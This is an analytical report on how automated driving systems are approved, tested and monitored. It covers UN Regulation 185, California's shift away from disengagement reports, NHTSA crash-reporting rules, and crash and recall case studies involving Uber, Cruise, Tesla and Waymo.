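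Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member states on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The agreement has 62 parties, so 13 objections by 30 January 2027 would block it. That seems unlikely after a unanimous vote, and GRVA's secretary expects the regulation to take effect in January. A country can also accept the regulation but announce that it will not apply the rules from the first day.

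Both texts require an ADS to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer needs a safety case and an audited safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities for finding and controlling hazards. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report safety problems. Sidley notes that the draft had requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but no numerical performance thresholds.

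To test the case of the woman in the dark coat with a fixed test, an official would pull a dummy across a track at a set speed and record whether the car stopped. Under the UN rules, the official instead asks how the manufacturer identified dark clothing in the rain as a hazard, why its simulator is credible for wet roads, and what the manufacturer will do if cars in service detect pedestrians later than predicted. The official can also ask for a demonstration. This questioning covers far more than one crossing, but the official needs to understand the system well enough to notice a weak answer.

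Manufacturers also have some say in how well a "competent and careful" human is assumed to drive. UNECE's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes that manufacturers explain how they apply the idea, and it does not presume that any one approach is better than the others. A small difference in the assumed reaction time can change the result. If the reference driver in the cut-in took 0.75 seconds to begin braking instead of 1.15, the distance needed would fall from 42 metres to 36. If a van started to cut in 38 metres ahead, a manufacturer that assumed the shorter time would count a collision as preventable, while one that assumed the longer time would not.

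Mutual recognition makes such differences matter more. Switzerland's representative asked in January whether the duties of approval authorities also apply to an authority that receives a vehicle approved elsewhere. Britain's representative replied that the provision on those duties covers only the authority that grants the approval. A manufacturer could therefore take a borderline safety case to whichever authority seems easiest to persuade. The UN's guidance should make authorities more consistent once it is final.

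### Whether manufacturers mark their own work

Critics of flexible criteria object that the manufacturer chooses the reference driver, selects the scenarios, runs the simulator and writes the safety argument. *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, an article in the German trade publication Autohaus, called the UN's requirements for driving skill modest. Industry also helped write the rules. CLEPA, the suppliers' association, says in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that its experts "helped engineer" the framework. Regulators could hardly have written it without such experts, but the experts' employers have an interest in rules their products can meet.

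The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supports safety cases but asks for more than the draft UN text contained. It wants approval before deployment, independent review of every safety case, public summaries and regular updates. Regulation 185 requires an authority to approve the vehicle, so it is an exaggeration to say that manufacturers under it are "marking their own work". That description would be fair in a country that adopted the safety case but let the manufacturer certify it.

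Defenders of the flexible approach reply that companies design products to pass fixed tests. Volkswagen was exposed in 2015 for programming its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and reduce their emissions only while it was running. Developers of driving systems can run into the same problem without cheating. If every approval test uses the same dummy, coat and walking speed, engineers will improve the software until it handles that crossing, and passing will be weak evidence that it can handle a slower pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The autopilots that passed tight merges and failed easier ones also show that a single pass proves little. GRVA's chair, Richard Damm, told AFP that the regulation "is not a compromise on safety".

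Each side is right about the other's method, but a test can be objective without being predictable. An authority could publish the rules for passing and keep the scenarios secret, drawing them at random from the conditions the manufacturer says its car can handle. Suppose a manufacturer claims its car hits fewer than one in 10,000 pedestrians at crossings in the rain, but the true figure is one in 100. In 300 randomly drawn crossings, the authority would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

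If the true figure were one in 1,000, the chance would be only 26%. Checking the claim itself would take about 30,000 crossings, which is possible only in a simulator, and the manufacturer normally owns the simulator. Surprise tests can therefore expose a safety case that is badly wrong, but to catch one that is slightly wrong, the authority still depends on the manufacturer's evidence and on what the cars do after release.

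## Disengagement reports and what has replaced them

For about a decade, the best-known public evidence of what self-driving cars did in testing came from annual reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Every company with a testing permit had to report its disengagements, and outsiders ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. In April 2026, the DMV replaced these reports with other data.

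### What companies had to report

Under the old rule, a disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or the test driver had to take control at once for safety. Companies reported how many miles they had tested on California's public roads and described the circumstances of each disengagement, including the weather, the road surface and any roadworks. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reports left out some testing in other states, on private roads and in simulators, and that different requirements applied to commercial service.

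Companies filed these figures for cars with a test driver, in reporting years that ended in November:

| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | 30,000 |
| Waymo, 2021 | 2.33 million | 292 | 8,000 |
| Waymo, 2023 | 3.67 million | 212 | 17,300 |
| Zoox, 2023 | 710,000 | 4 | 178,000 |

Miles per disengagement can be a misleading measure of how good a system is. By this measure, Waymo's system became almost four times worse in 2021, but Waymo was moving much of its testing to San Francisco that year, where the streets are far harder. By the same measure, Zoox's system was ten times as good as Waymo's in 2023, yet that year Waymo began charging the public for driverless rides in San Francisco, which Zoox was not yet ready to do. Chance doesn't explain Zoox's lead. Zoox had only four disengagements, so its true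 figure could plausibly have been as low as 69,000 miles per disengagement, but that is still four times Waymo's.

### How the safer system gets the worse number

Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Test roads | City centre, including wet nights | Quiet suburbs by day |
| Dangerous encounters | 1,000 | 50 |
| Share that the software mishandles | 1% | 10% |
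| Takeovers because the software got it wrong | 10 | 5 |
| Takeovers by a cautious driver, just in case | 40 | 0 |
| Miles per disengagement | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Company B's disengagement rate is a tenth of Company A's, although its software is ten times as likely to mishandle a dangerous encounter. Company A drives on harder roads than Company B, which multiplies its disengagements by 20, and its test drivers are more cautious, which multiplies them by 5. Its better software divides them by only 10. Company B's software would have made 100 mistakes on Company A's roads.

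Company A could improve its miles per disengagement by moving half its testing to the suburbs. With the same software, it would have about 26 disengagements instead of 50, or one every 3,800 miles. It would also lose half its miles on wet nights in the city, which it needs most. Judging companies by this ratio gives them a reason to avoid rare and difficult conditions.

Companies also had to decide which takeovers to count. If a test driver braked early for a pedestrian, one company might report it, while another might leave it out after replaying the event in a simulator and concluding that the car would have stopped anyway. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the rule's text listed only failures and takeovers that safety required. Two companies whose cars performed the same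 over a year of testing could therefore have filed very different counts.

The ratio could even penalise good engineering, because a car that detects its frozen camera and hands control to the test driver has a disengagement. If the same car missed the fault, it would have none unless the driver spotted the problem or the frozen image led to a visible mistake.

Lin and colleagues note that the DMV described the reports as records of each permit holder's activity. It never presented them as a ranking. The paper argues more broadly that even accurate data can be unsuitable for comparing companies if they had different opportunities to fail or decided for themselves what to record.

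### What the reports were good for

The descriptions of disengagements were more useful than the counts. An entry such as "late detection of a pedestrian, wet road, night" gives other developers and regulators a case to add to their test lists. The reports were also a rare public source of information about near misses, in which nobody was hurt because a human stepped in.

Adding up disengagement causes across companies is less reliable. Lin and colleagues cite earlier analyses that found large differences between manufacturers in how they reported disengagements and where they drove. If one company tests at night and another doesn't, the number of night-time disengagements mostly reflects that choice.

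Abdel-Aty and Ding compared 2,100 accidents involving automated driving or driver assistance, taken from California and federal reports, with 35,113 accidents involving human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that they found accidents with automation less likely in most matched conditions but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. Low sun and fading light are plausible causes, so the result is a good reason to test at those hours. It is weaker evidence about driverless cars because the study combined them with driver assistance.

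### What California asks for now

The new rules replace disengagements with the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", a term from SAE's taxonomy. The DMV defines it as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving. A company has to report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to such a failure.

The California DMV also collects data on immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, and has expanded its collision reports. Companies submit operating data monthly or quarterly instead of once a year, so the department can notice problems while the same software may still be in use. It can demand information about a particular incident.

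An immobilisation counts only if the car is operating without a driver. The DMV's examples of the manual intervention involved are a person getting in to drive the car and a remote driver moving a car that has no controls. If only such interventions count, the figures may leave out a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes while it waits for advice from a remote worker and then drives off by itself. Many of the delays during San Francisco's power cut began with waits like this.

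The DMV's reason for the main change is that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It wants data on system failures, not on operational decisions or "conservative safety practices". California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, from December 2025, records support from commenters who objected that counting every routine deactivation was burdensome and drew attention away from the serious ones. Others complained that the draft didn't make clear what manual intervention meant, so the DMV added its examples.

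The complaint about routine deactivations is fair, but the new definition excludes too much. Suppose a test driver brakes for the woman in the dark coat because the car hasn't detected her, even though every sensor and computer is working as designed. The company had to report this as a disengagement under the old rule, but apparently doesn't under the new definition, because nothing malfunctioned or degraded. The danger came from an inadequate design, which is the kind of danger that ISO 21448 covers.

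A company could read "degradation" more broadly and include any loss of performance in rain or darkness. The DMV's stated interest in "actual performance issues" gives that reading some support. But the department also stresses that the duty applies only to takeovers in response to a system failure, so the narrower reading is more natural. The two rules would then treat some typical events as follows:

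| Event | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| A camera fails and the test driver takes over | Disengagement | System failure |
| Spray covers a lens, the car loses track of traffic and the driver takes over | Disengagement | Probably a system failure, through degradation |
| All parts work, the car misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes | Disengagement | Apparently not a system failure |
| The car is doing well but the driver takes over near a school | Depended on the company's judgement | Not a system failure |
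| A driverless car gets stuck and someone has to drive it away | Disengagement if safety required the switch | Immobilisation |

The missed pedestrian might still appear as a hard-braking event. However, a good test driver brakes early and gently, or steers round her, so the best drivers would produce the fewest of these events. Hard braking is also an ambiguous measure because it is sometimes the right response, such as when a car stops sharply for a child.

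In the earlier example, 10 of Company A's 50 disengagements were real mistakes. If 2 of those came from malfunctions and 8 from weaknesses in the design, the new rule would reduce the 50 reports to 2. It would remove the 40 precautionary takeovers, which meant little, but also the 8 reports that could teach other developers the most about edge cases. The DMV could have kept those 8 by requiring a report whenever a replay showed that the car would have hit something or come very close. These reports would depend on the accuracy of the company's simulator, but they would still be better than no record.

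### What triggers a federal crash report

The federal regulator, NHTSA, has never collected disengagements. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has instead required named companies, 106 of them at the latest count, to report crashes. The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. It covers both automated driving and Level 2 driver assistance:

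| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report for this alone |
| Other damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
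| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

A crash is reportable only if the automation was on at some point during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. A company is therefore not exempt just because its test driver took control two seconds before impact. It must also report an alleged crash as soon as it hears of it, without waiting to confirm it. Penalties for failing to report can reach $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

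In its 2025 amendment, NHTSA dropped one-day reports, most duplicate reports and some fields on the form, and added the $1,000 threshold. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* that the new version exempts some crashes that companies previously had to report and does little about underreporting.

The renewal began in March 2026 with NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), which predicts 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving. Most of the fourteen comments NHTSA received were supportive but asked for changes. According to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA kept the order as it was and applied in May for another three years of approval. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a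 permanent regulation.

AAMVA, the association of state motor vehicle administrators, argued that patterns of minor failures in particular conditions can be the first signs of a systematic defect. NHTSA replied that reports of minor collisions are less likely to lead to action, and that adding near misses would increase the burden on companies. NHTSA's approach makes sense for investigating crashes, but recent events in rare conditions support AAMVA's argument. Waymo vehicles entered closed freeway lanes 11 times this autumn without causing a collision, so the order didn't require the company to report any of these entries. It also doesn't require a report when a car stops in a dangerous place, as long as nobody hits it. NHTSA can still learn of such events from complaints, the press or its own investigations.

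### Weather, light and road surface

The older federal form recorded weather, road surface and lighting. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the data fields, lists rain, snow and fog among the weather conditions, and dry, wet, and snowy or icy among the road surfaces. For lighting, companies could choose daylight, dawn or dusk, darkness with street lamps, or darkness without them. An analyst could therefore pick out crashes on wet, unlit roads.

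The current form still covers weather and the road, but it probably no longer has a lighting field. California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* (2025), which relies on the federal definitions, has no column for light. Jang combined the old and new federal files and could check lighting against a coded entry in only 1,050 of 2,653 crashes. The time of the crash is a poor substitute, because the public federal data give the month but not the day. At 6:45 pm in San Francisco, it is dark on March 1 but still light on March 31. Even the exact date wouldn't show whether the street lamps were working.

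California's template has columns for rain, fog, falling snow, wet roads, roadworks and missing lane markings, but none for ice or snow on the road. A company would have to enter either as a degraded surface or explain it in the free-text crash narrative.

Federal rules let companies ask to withhold only three fields as business secrets: the narrative, the version of the automation, and whether the car was inside its ODD. An outsider would need these fields most to work out whether an unusual condition had caused a particular release to fail. NHTSA also removes addresses and other personal details.

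Early reports are often incomplete. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company may learn immediately from the car's data that an airbag deployed, but not know the surface conditions. The company must update a five-day report when it learns new facts about damage, injuries or the narrative, but not when it learns only the weather or road surface, so an "unknown" in those fields may never change.

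Even public narratives can omit important facts. Jang used a language model to read the narratives and compared the results with the coded fields. In at least 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment, the narrative didn't mention the airbag. The model's results also tended to reflect the company's point of view. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these from the narratives.

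### Crash counts without miles

NHTSA doesn't collect mileage under the order, and told commenters that the programme isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The raw counts are also misleading. Jang started with 3,773 filings and was left with 2,668 separate crashes on public roads in which the automation was confirmed to be on. Companies also describe driverless cars differently. Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered "remote", so an analyst who selected only "none" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

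Towing is also a poor guide to crash severity. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Jang attributes this to fleets towing any car that can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight.

The reports are much more informative when a company publishes its mileage. Jang cites a 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The finding is valuable support for Waymo's own analyses because the researchers don't work for the company.

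Jang's own method doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types. The share of self-driving vehicles' crashes that involved only one vehicle was between 19% and 56% of the share for human drivers, depending on which crashes count as reportable. The difference is solid, but it can't show who crashes more often, since one type's share can fall when another type becomes more common.

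California's new mileage data should help researchers calculate crash rates for more companies. To calculate rates for rare conditions, they would need miles broken down by weather and light. If a company reports two crashes on rainy nights and ten million miles in total, researchers can't tell whether it drove 10,000 of those miles on rainy nights or a million.

### The UN duty to report occurrences

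Under the UN rules of June 2026, manufacturers must report safety-relevant "occurrences", a wider category than crashes. Earlier UN guidelines on validating automated driving gave examples such as a car operating outside its ODD, failing to reach a minimal risk condition, or revealing a dangerous scenario that nobody had identified. Under such a rule, a manufacturer could have to report a car that entered a closed lane without hitting anything, although this wouldn't require a crash report in the United States.

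The UN approach suits edge cases better in principle, but it relies more on the manufacturer's judgement. It is clear whether an airbag has deployed, but someone at the company has to recognise that a late detection on a wet night was a new scenario rather than just a close call. The definitions can also leave gaps, such as the one SAE found in the draft concerning cars that stop in unsafe places.

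Under Regulation 185, the reports would go to the approval authorities, whereas NHTSA publishes its crash reports every month, with redactions. The public could therefore learn less from Regulation 185's wider reporting duty unless the authorities release what they receive. The regulation is not yet in force, so the system is untested.

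## Crashes and recalls that exposed untested conditions

A crash report usually records what a car hit and how much damage it did, but not why the developer's tests had missed the weakness. After the worst crashes, investigators also try to find that out. The company may not have imagined the scenario, may have imagined it but tested too few versions of it, or may have tested it but got a wrong result or ignored the result. The remedy depends on which of these happened, since more testing won't help a company that ignores its results.

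### Uber in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental ADS, and one operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents but can't issue rules, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives this sequence:

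| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Along the next lane and nowhere, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
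| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 44 mph (19.7 metres per second), the car was about 110 metres away when they first detected her. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in 38 metres.

Uber's software failed to predict the pedestrian's path. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate her movement and treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it predicted that she would continue along her lane. In both cases, it did not predict that she would enter the car's path until she was almost in it. The NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

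Uber had also delayed emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to act. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the car would only sound an alert and slow down gradually. In Tempe, the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg, and ended with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit her at about 39 mph. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph and given her slightly longer to get clear.

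A delay like this is tolerable only if a human is ready to brake. The operator was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019), and less than five months earlier Uber had cut its crews from two people to one. The Volvo's own emergency braking was also off, as it always was when Uber's computer was driving, so safety depended on an operator whose attention nobody was checking.

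NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. The unit that tested the cars had no safety division of its own and no formal safety plan.

Uber removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. At 44 mph, the car would then have been about 79 metres away, and even gentle braking at 4 metres per second squared would have stopped it in 49 metres. Uber's result is therefore believable for that crossing, but it is weaker evidence about other crossings because the engineers already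 knew what the software had to detect.

The NTSB also recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads. NHTSA responded in March 2020 (NHTSA, 2020), but the assessments are still voluntary.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The car, which belonged to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, hit her too and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

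Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause, and IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises the findings. Before the first collision, the car correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle. After hitting her, it wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after this kind of side impact, but a correct classification would have triggered an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car was also wrong about the woman's location and its own position.

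Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. The other vehicle was only about one car length ahead, and the Cruise car was travelling at about 19 mph, or 8.5 metres per second. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed nearly 8 metres to stop. It could hardly have avoided the pedestrian once she was in its lane. Koopman (2024) analysed the published reports and thinks developers should still learn from the moments before she entered the lane. A car that detects a pedestrian in danger in the next lane, or a crash beside it, can slow down before it can predict where anyone will end up.

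The dragging was much more clearly avoidable. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have done better, because they would have realised that someone had been in front of the car and was no longer visible. The Cruise software had tracked the woman until the collision but did not treat her disappearance as a reason to stay still.

Cruise had evidently thought about what its cars should do after a crash, because the software chose between different responses. It is much less clear what Cruise had tested. The public version of Exponent's analysis is partly redacted, and the accompanying report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel deals mainly with what Cruise told regulators. Luu writes in notes on the report that the firm left the safety of the cars and of Cruise's processes to people with more technical expertise. Cruise most likely tested crashes in which the point of contact was easy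 to identify, but no published document confirms this.

A suitable track test would start after the collision. Testers would place a dummy under the front, side or rear of a stationary car, give the software the wrong impact location, and check whether the car tried to move. They wouldn't need to anticipate a pedestrian being thrown from another lane, because many kinds of crash can trap someone under a car.

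In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a similar crash. It estimated that, with the old software, such a crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise would have needed 30 million miles of ordinary driving without a repeat to show that the new rate was below once every 10 million miles, so it had to rely on staged and simulated crashes.

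The company suffered more from how it handled the aftermath. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, the state said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive had resigned, nine other executives had lost their jobs and Cruise had laid off 24% of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

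### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. The federal investigation therefore covers both whether the cameras can see and whether the car warns the driver in time when they can't.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also describes other crashes, drawn from Tesla's responses, in which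 FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late alert is nearly useless at high speed. Suppose a driver travelling at 65 mph takes two seconds to look up and start braking, and the car then slows at 7 metres per second squared. To stop behind a stationary vehicle, the driver needs the alert when that vehicle is about 118 metres away, or four seconds before the car would hit it. If a test records only whether an alert appeared, a system could pass by warning the driver half a second before impact.

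Tesla had plainly anticipated that its cameras could be blinded, because when it began to drop radar in mid-2021, it introduced a system to detect when their view had degraded. It started to develop an update to that system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, but probably not the other six. Tesla also told NHTSA about limitations in its data and labelling, which NHTSA believes could have led Tesla to under-report crashes.

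The latest published step is a letter of 2 July 2026, with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 requests, and several of them would help to establish what Tesla had tested:

- How far away can the system detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, compared with clear conditions?
- How many examples of fog, glare and dust did Tesla use to train, validate and test the software that detects a degraded view, and how often was that software right?
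- When Tesla reduced false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, did the system start to miss more real hazards?
- Why did Tesla change a degraded-view alert from red to yellow in 2024 and remove its chime?

NHTSA also asks for all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. It is unclear from the title what the document contains. If it reports tests in which radar detected hazards that the cameras missed, Tesla had a warning and chose to go on without radar. The company may instead have tested too narrowly, if the document covers only a few unusual cases.

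Part of Tesla's defence is a "direct photon-counting" method, which the company said in April 2025 eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. NHTSA did not know in March which cars had it, and wants the test results. Such processing could plausibly help with glare, where light from the object still reaches the camera, but not with dense fog or dust. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

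NHTSA has also asked Tesla to define "regressions" because the term appears often in Tesla's internal documents. Software engineers normally use it for something that stopped working after an update. Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a regression.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. By then the school district in Austin, Texas, was recording more cases with cameras on its buses, including one in which a car drove on while a student was still crossing.

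Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features had not caused the fault until Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, in a release dated 20 August 2025 that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After the change, when a car had stopped correctly for a school bus, the software could classify it as blocking the bus and make it drive on to get out of the way.

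The first event Waymo knows of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October the company decided on a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule. It installed the new software in stages between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the filing listed 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

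Waymo had planned for school buses. Its engineers had written two sensible rules, one for stopping and another for not blocking the bus, but the new predictions brought them into conflict. Waymo doesn't say whether it had tested the August release on school buses. If it had, the tests may have missed the fault because they ended too soon. The cars usually slowed or stopped first, so a test that ended when the car came to rest would have recorded a pass.

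### How engineers validate a software fix

Waymo's recall report says that the hotfix followed "successful validation" but doesn't describe it. For a fault like this one, engineers would normally work through these steps:

1. They re-run the encounters that went wrong, starting with the old software. It has to fail in the simulator as it did on the road. If it doesn't, the simulator is missing something that caused the fault, and a pass by the new software proves nothing. The simulated bus has to react to the car, and each run has to continue until the bus has driven away.
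2. They test variants. The bus may be ahead, oncoming or emerging from a driveway. Its lights may be hidden, other drivers may pass it illegally, or someone behind may honk. An ambulance may arrive while the car is waiting.
3. They check for new faults by running the new software on the rest of the scenario catalogue, especially on cases where the old behaviour was right. A car that never moves near a school bus might block a fire engine, or wait for an hour behind a broken-down bus with its arm stuck out.
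4. They release the software to part of the fleet first, and decide beforehand what result would make them withdraw it.

The new software must handle all 12 cited encounters, but doing so shows little about how often it would fail in others like them. Even with no failures in those 12, the failure rate in encounters of that kind could still be as high as 22%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even that limit may be too low, because the engineers wrote the fix with those encounters in mind. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take about 300 representative encounters without a failure.

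The check for new faults should have caught the August regression. The change that caused it was unrelated to school buses, so an engineer who re-tested only the behaviour that the update was meant to improve would not have tested the car with a school bus.

The fleet's record after a release is another test, but it takes time. Suppose a city records two violations a week and the fix prevents only half of them. The chance of a week without violations is then still 37%, and the chance of three such weeks in a row is 5%. Holidays don't count, because the buses aren't running.

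### Why the violations continued

Waymo's robotaxis kept illegally passing school buses in Austin after a software update meant to stop them. TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reported that at least five of the school district's first 19 cases came after Waymo said it had updated the software on 17 November. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) put the total at 24 by mid-January, so at least ten cases followed the update.

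The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin had issued Waymo 20 citations by 5 December, but Waymo's recall report five days later linked only 12 citations to the fault it described. At least eight other citations must have had a different cause or one that Waymo had not yet identified. The hotfix may well have cured the described fault, but even a fix fully validated against one cause can leave cars breaking the law for other reasons.

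On 12 January 2026, in clear weather, an empty Waymo car in Austin met an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident in detail, but it is preliminary and doesn't yet explain the worker's answer.

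A simulation of the driving software alone would probably have recorded a pass up to that point, because the car stopped and asked for help. To find this failure, testers have to include the remote staff, give them the same video and time they have in real operation, and deliberately send the car wrong answers. Asking a person isn't automatically safer. Suppose a car refers 100 unclear buses to remote staff, and its own best guess would have been wrong about five of them. If the staff also get 5% of their answers wrong, the referrals add delay without reducing errors. A more cautious design would let the car proceed after a "No" from staff only if its own cameras didn't show an extended stop arm.

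In December, Waymo sought more data by testing its software on real school buses provided by the Austin district. Such tests are a good way to record how the lights and arms look from different angles, but they can easily leave out impatient drivers. In the January case, four other vehicles had already passed the bus before Waymo's car moved.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its earlier investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, on 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the remedy was complete. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. The number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo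 School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell after the update.

Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That period includes roughly five months of school, excluding the summer holidays. Austin alone would have recorded more than 25 violations in that time if they had continued at the rate of at least ten in the eight weeks after the fix. Something has almost certainly improved, whether the software, the remote staff's work or the cars' routes.

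Citations don't capture every time a Waymo car passes a stopped school bus, though, because they depend on a camera on the bus and on someone following up the recording. The first event in Waymo's chronology did not lead to a citation. Waymo should be able to give NHTSA a better measure by using its logs to count how many stopped school buses its cars have met since March and how many they passed.

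The company also said in December 2025 that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). That may be true, but human drivers are a poor standard here, since five of them passed the bus in Austin on 12 January. The UN rules use the standard of a careful and competent driver, who would not have passed it.

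Like the fix for school buses, Waymo's June software update proved too narrow. Rivers reported that the company's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after the update.

### Sorting the cases

It is harder than it looks to say which cases nobody imagined, which the developer tested too narrowly, and which involved a result that was wrong or that the company ignored. The Tempe crash alone has to appear twice:

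| Decision or fault | What the developer had considered | What it missed or accepted | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's path prediction | Pedestrians at crosswalks | Pedestrians anywhere else | Not imagined, at least in the design |
| Uber's braking delay | Emergencies and false alarms | An operator who isn't looking | A known danger, left to a weak safeguard |
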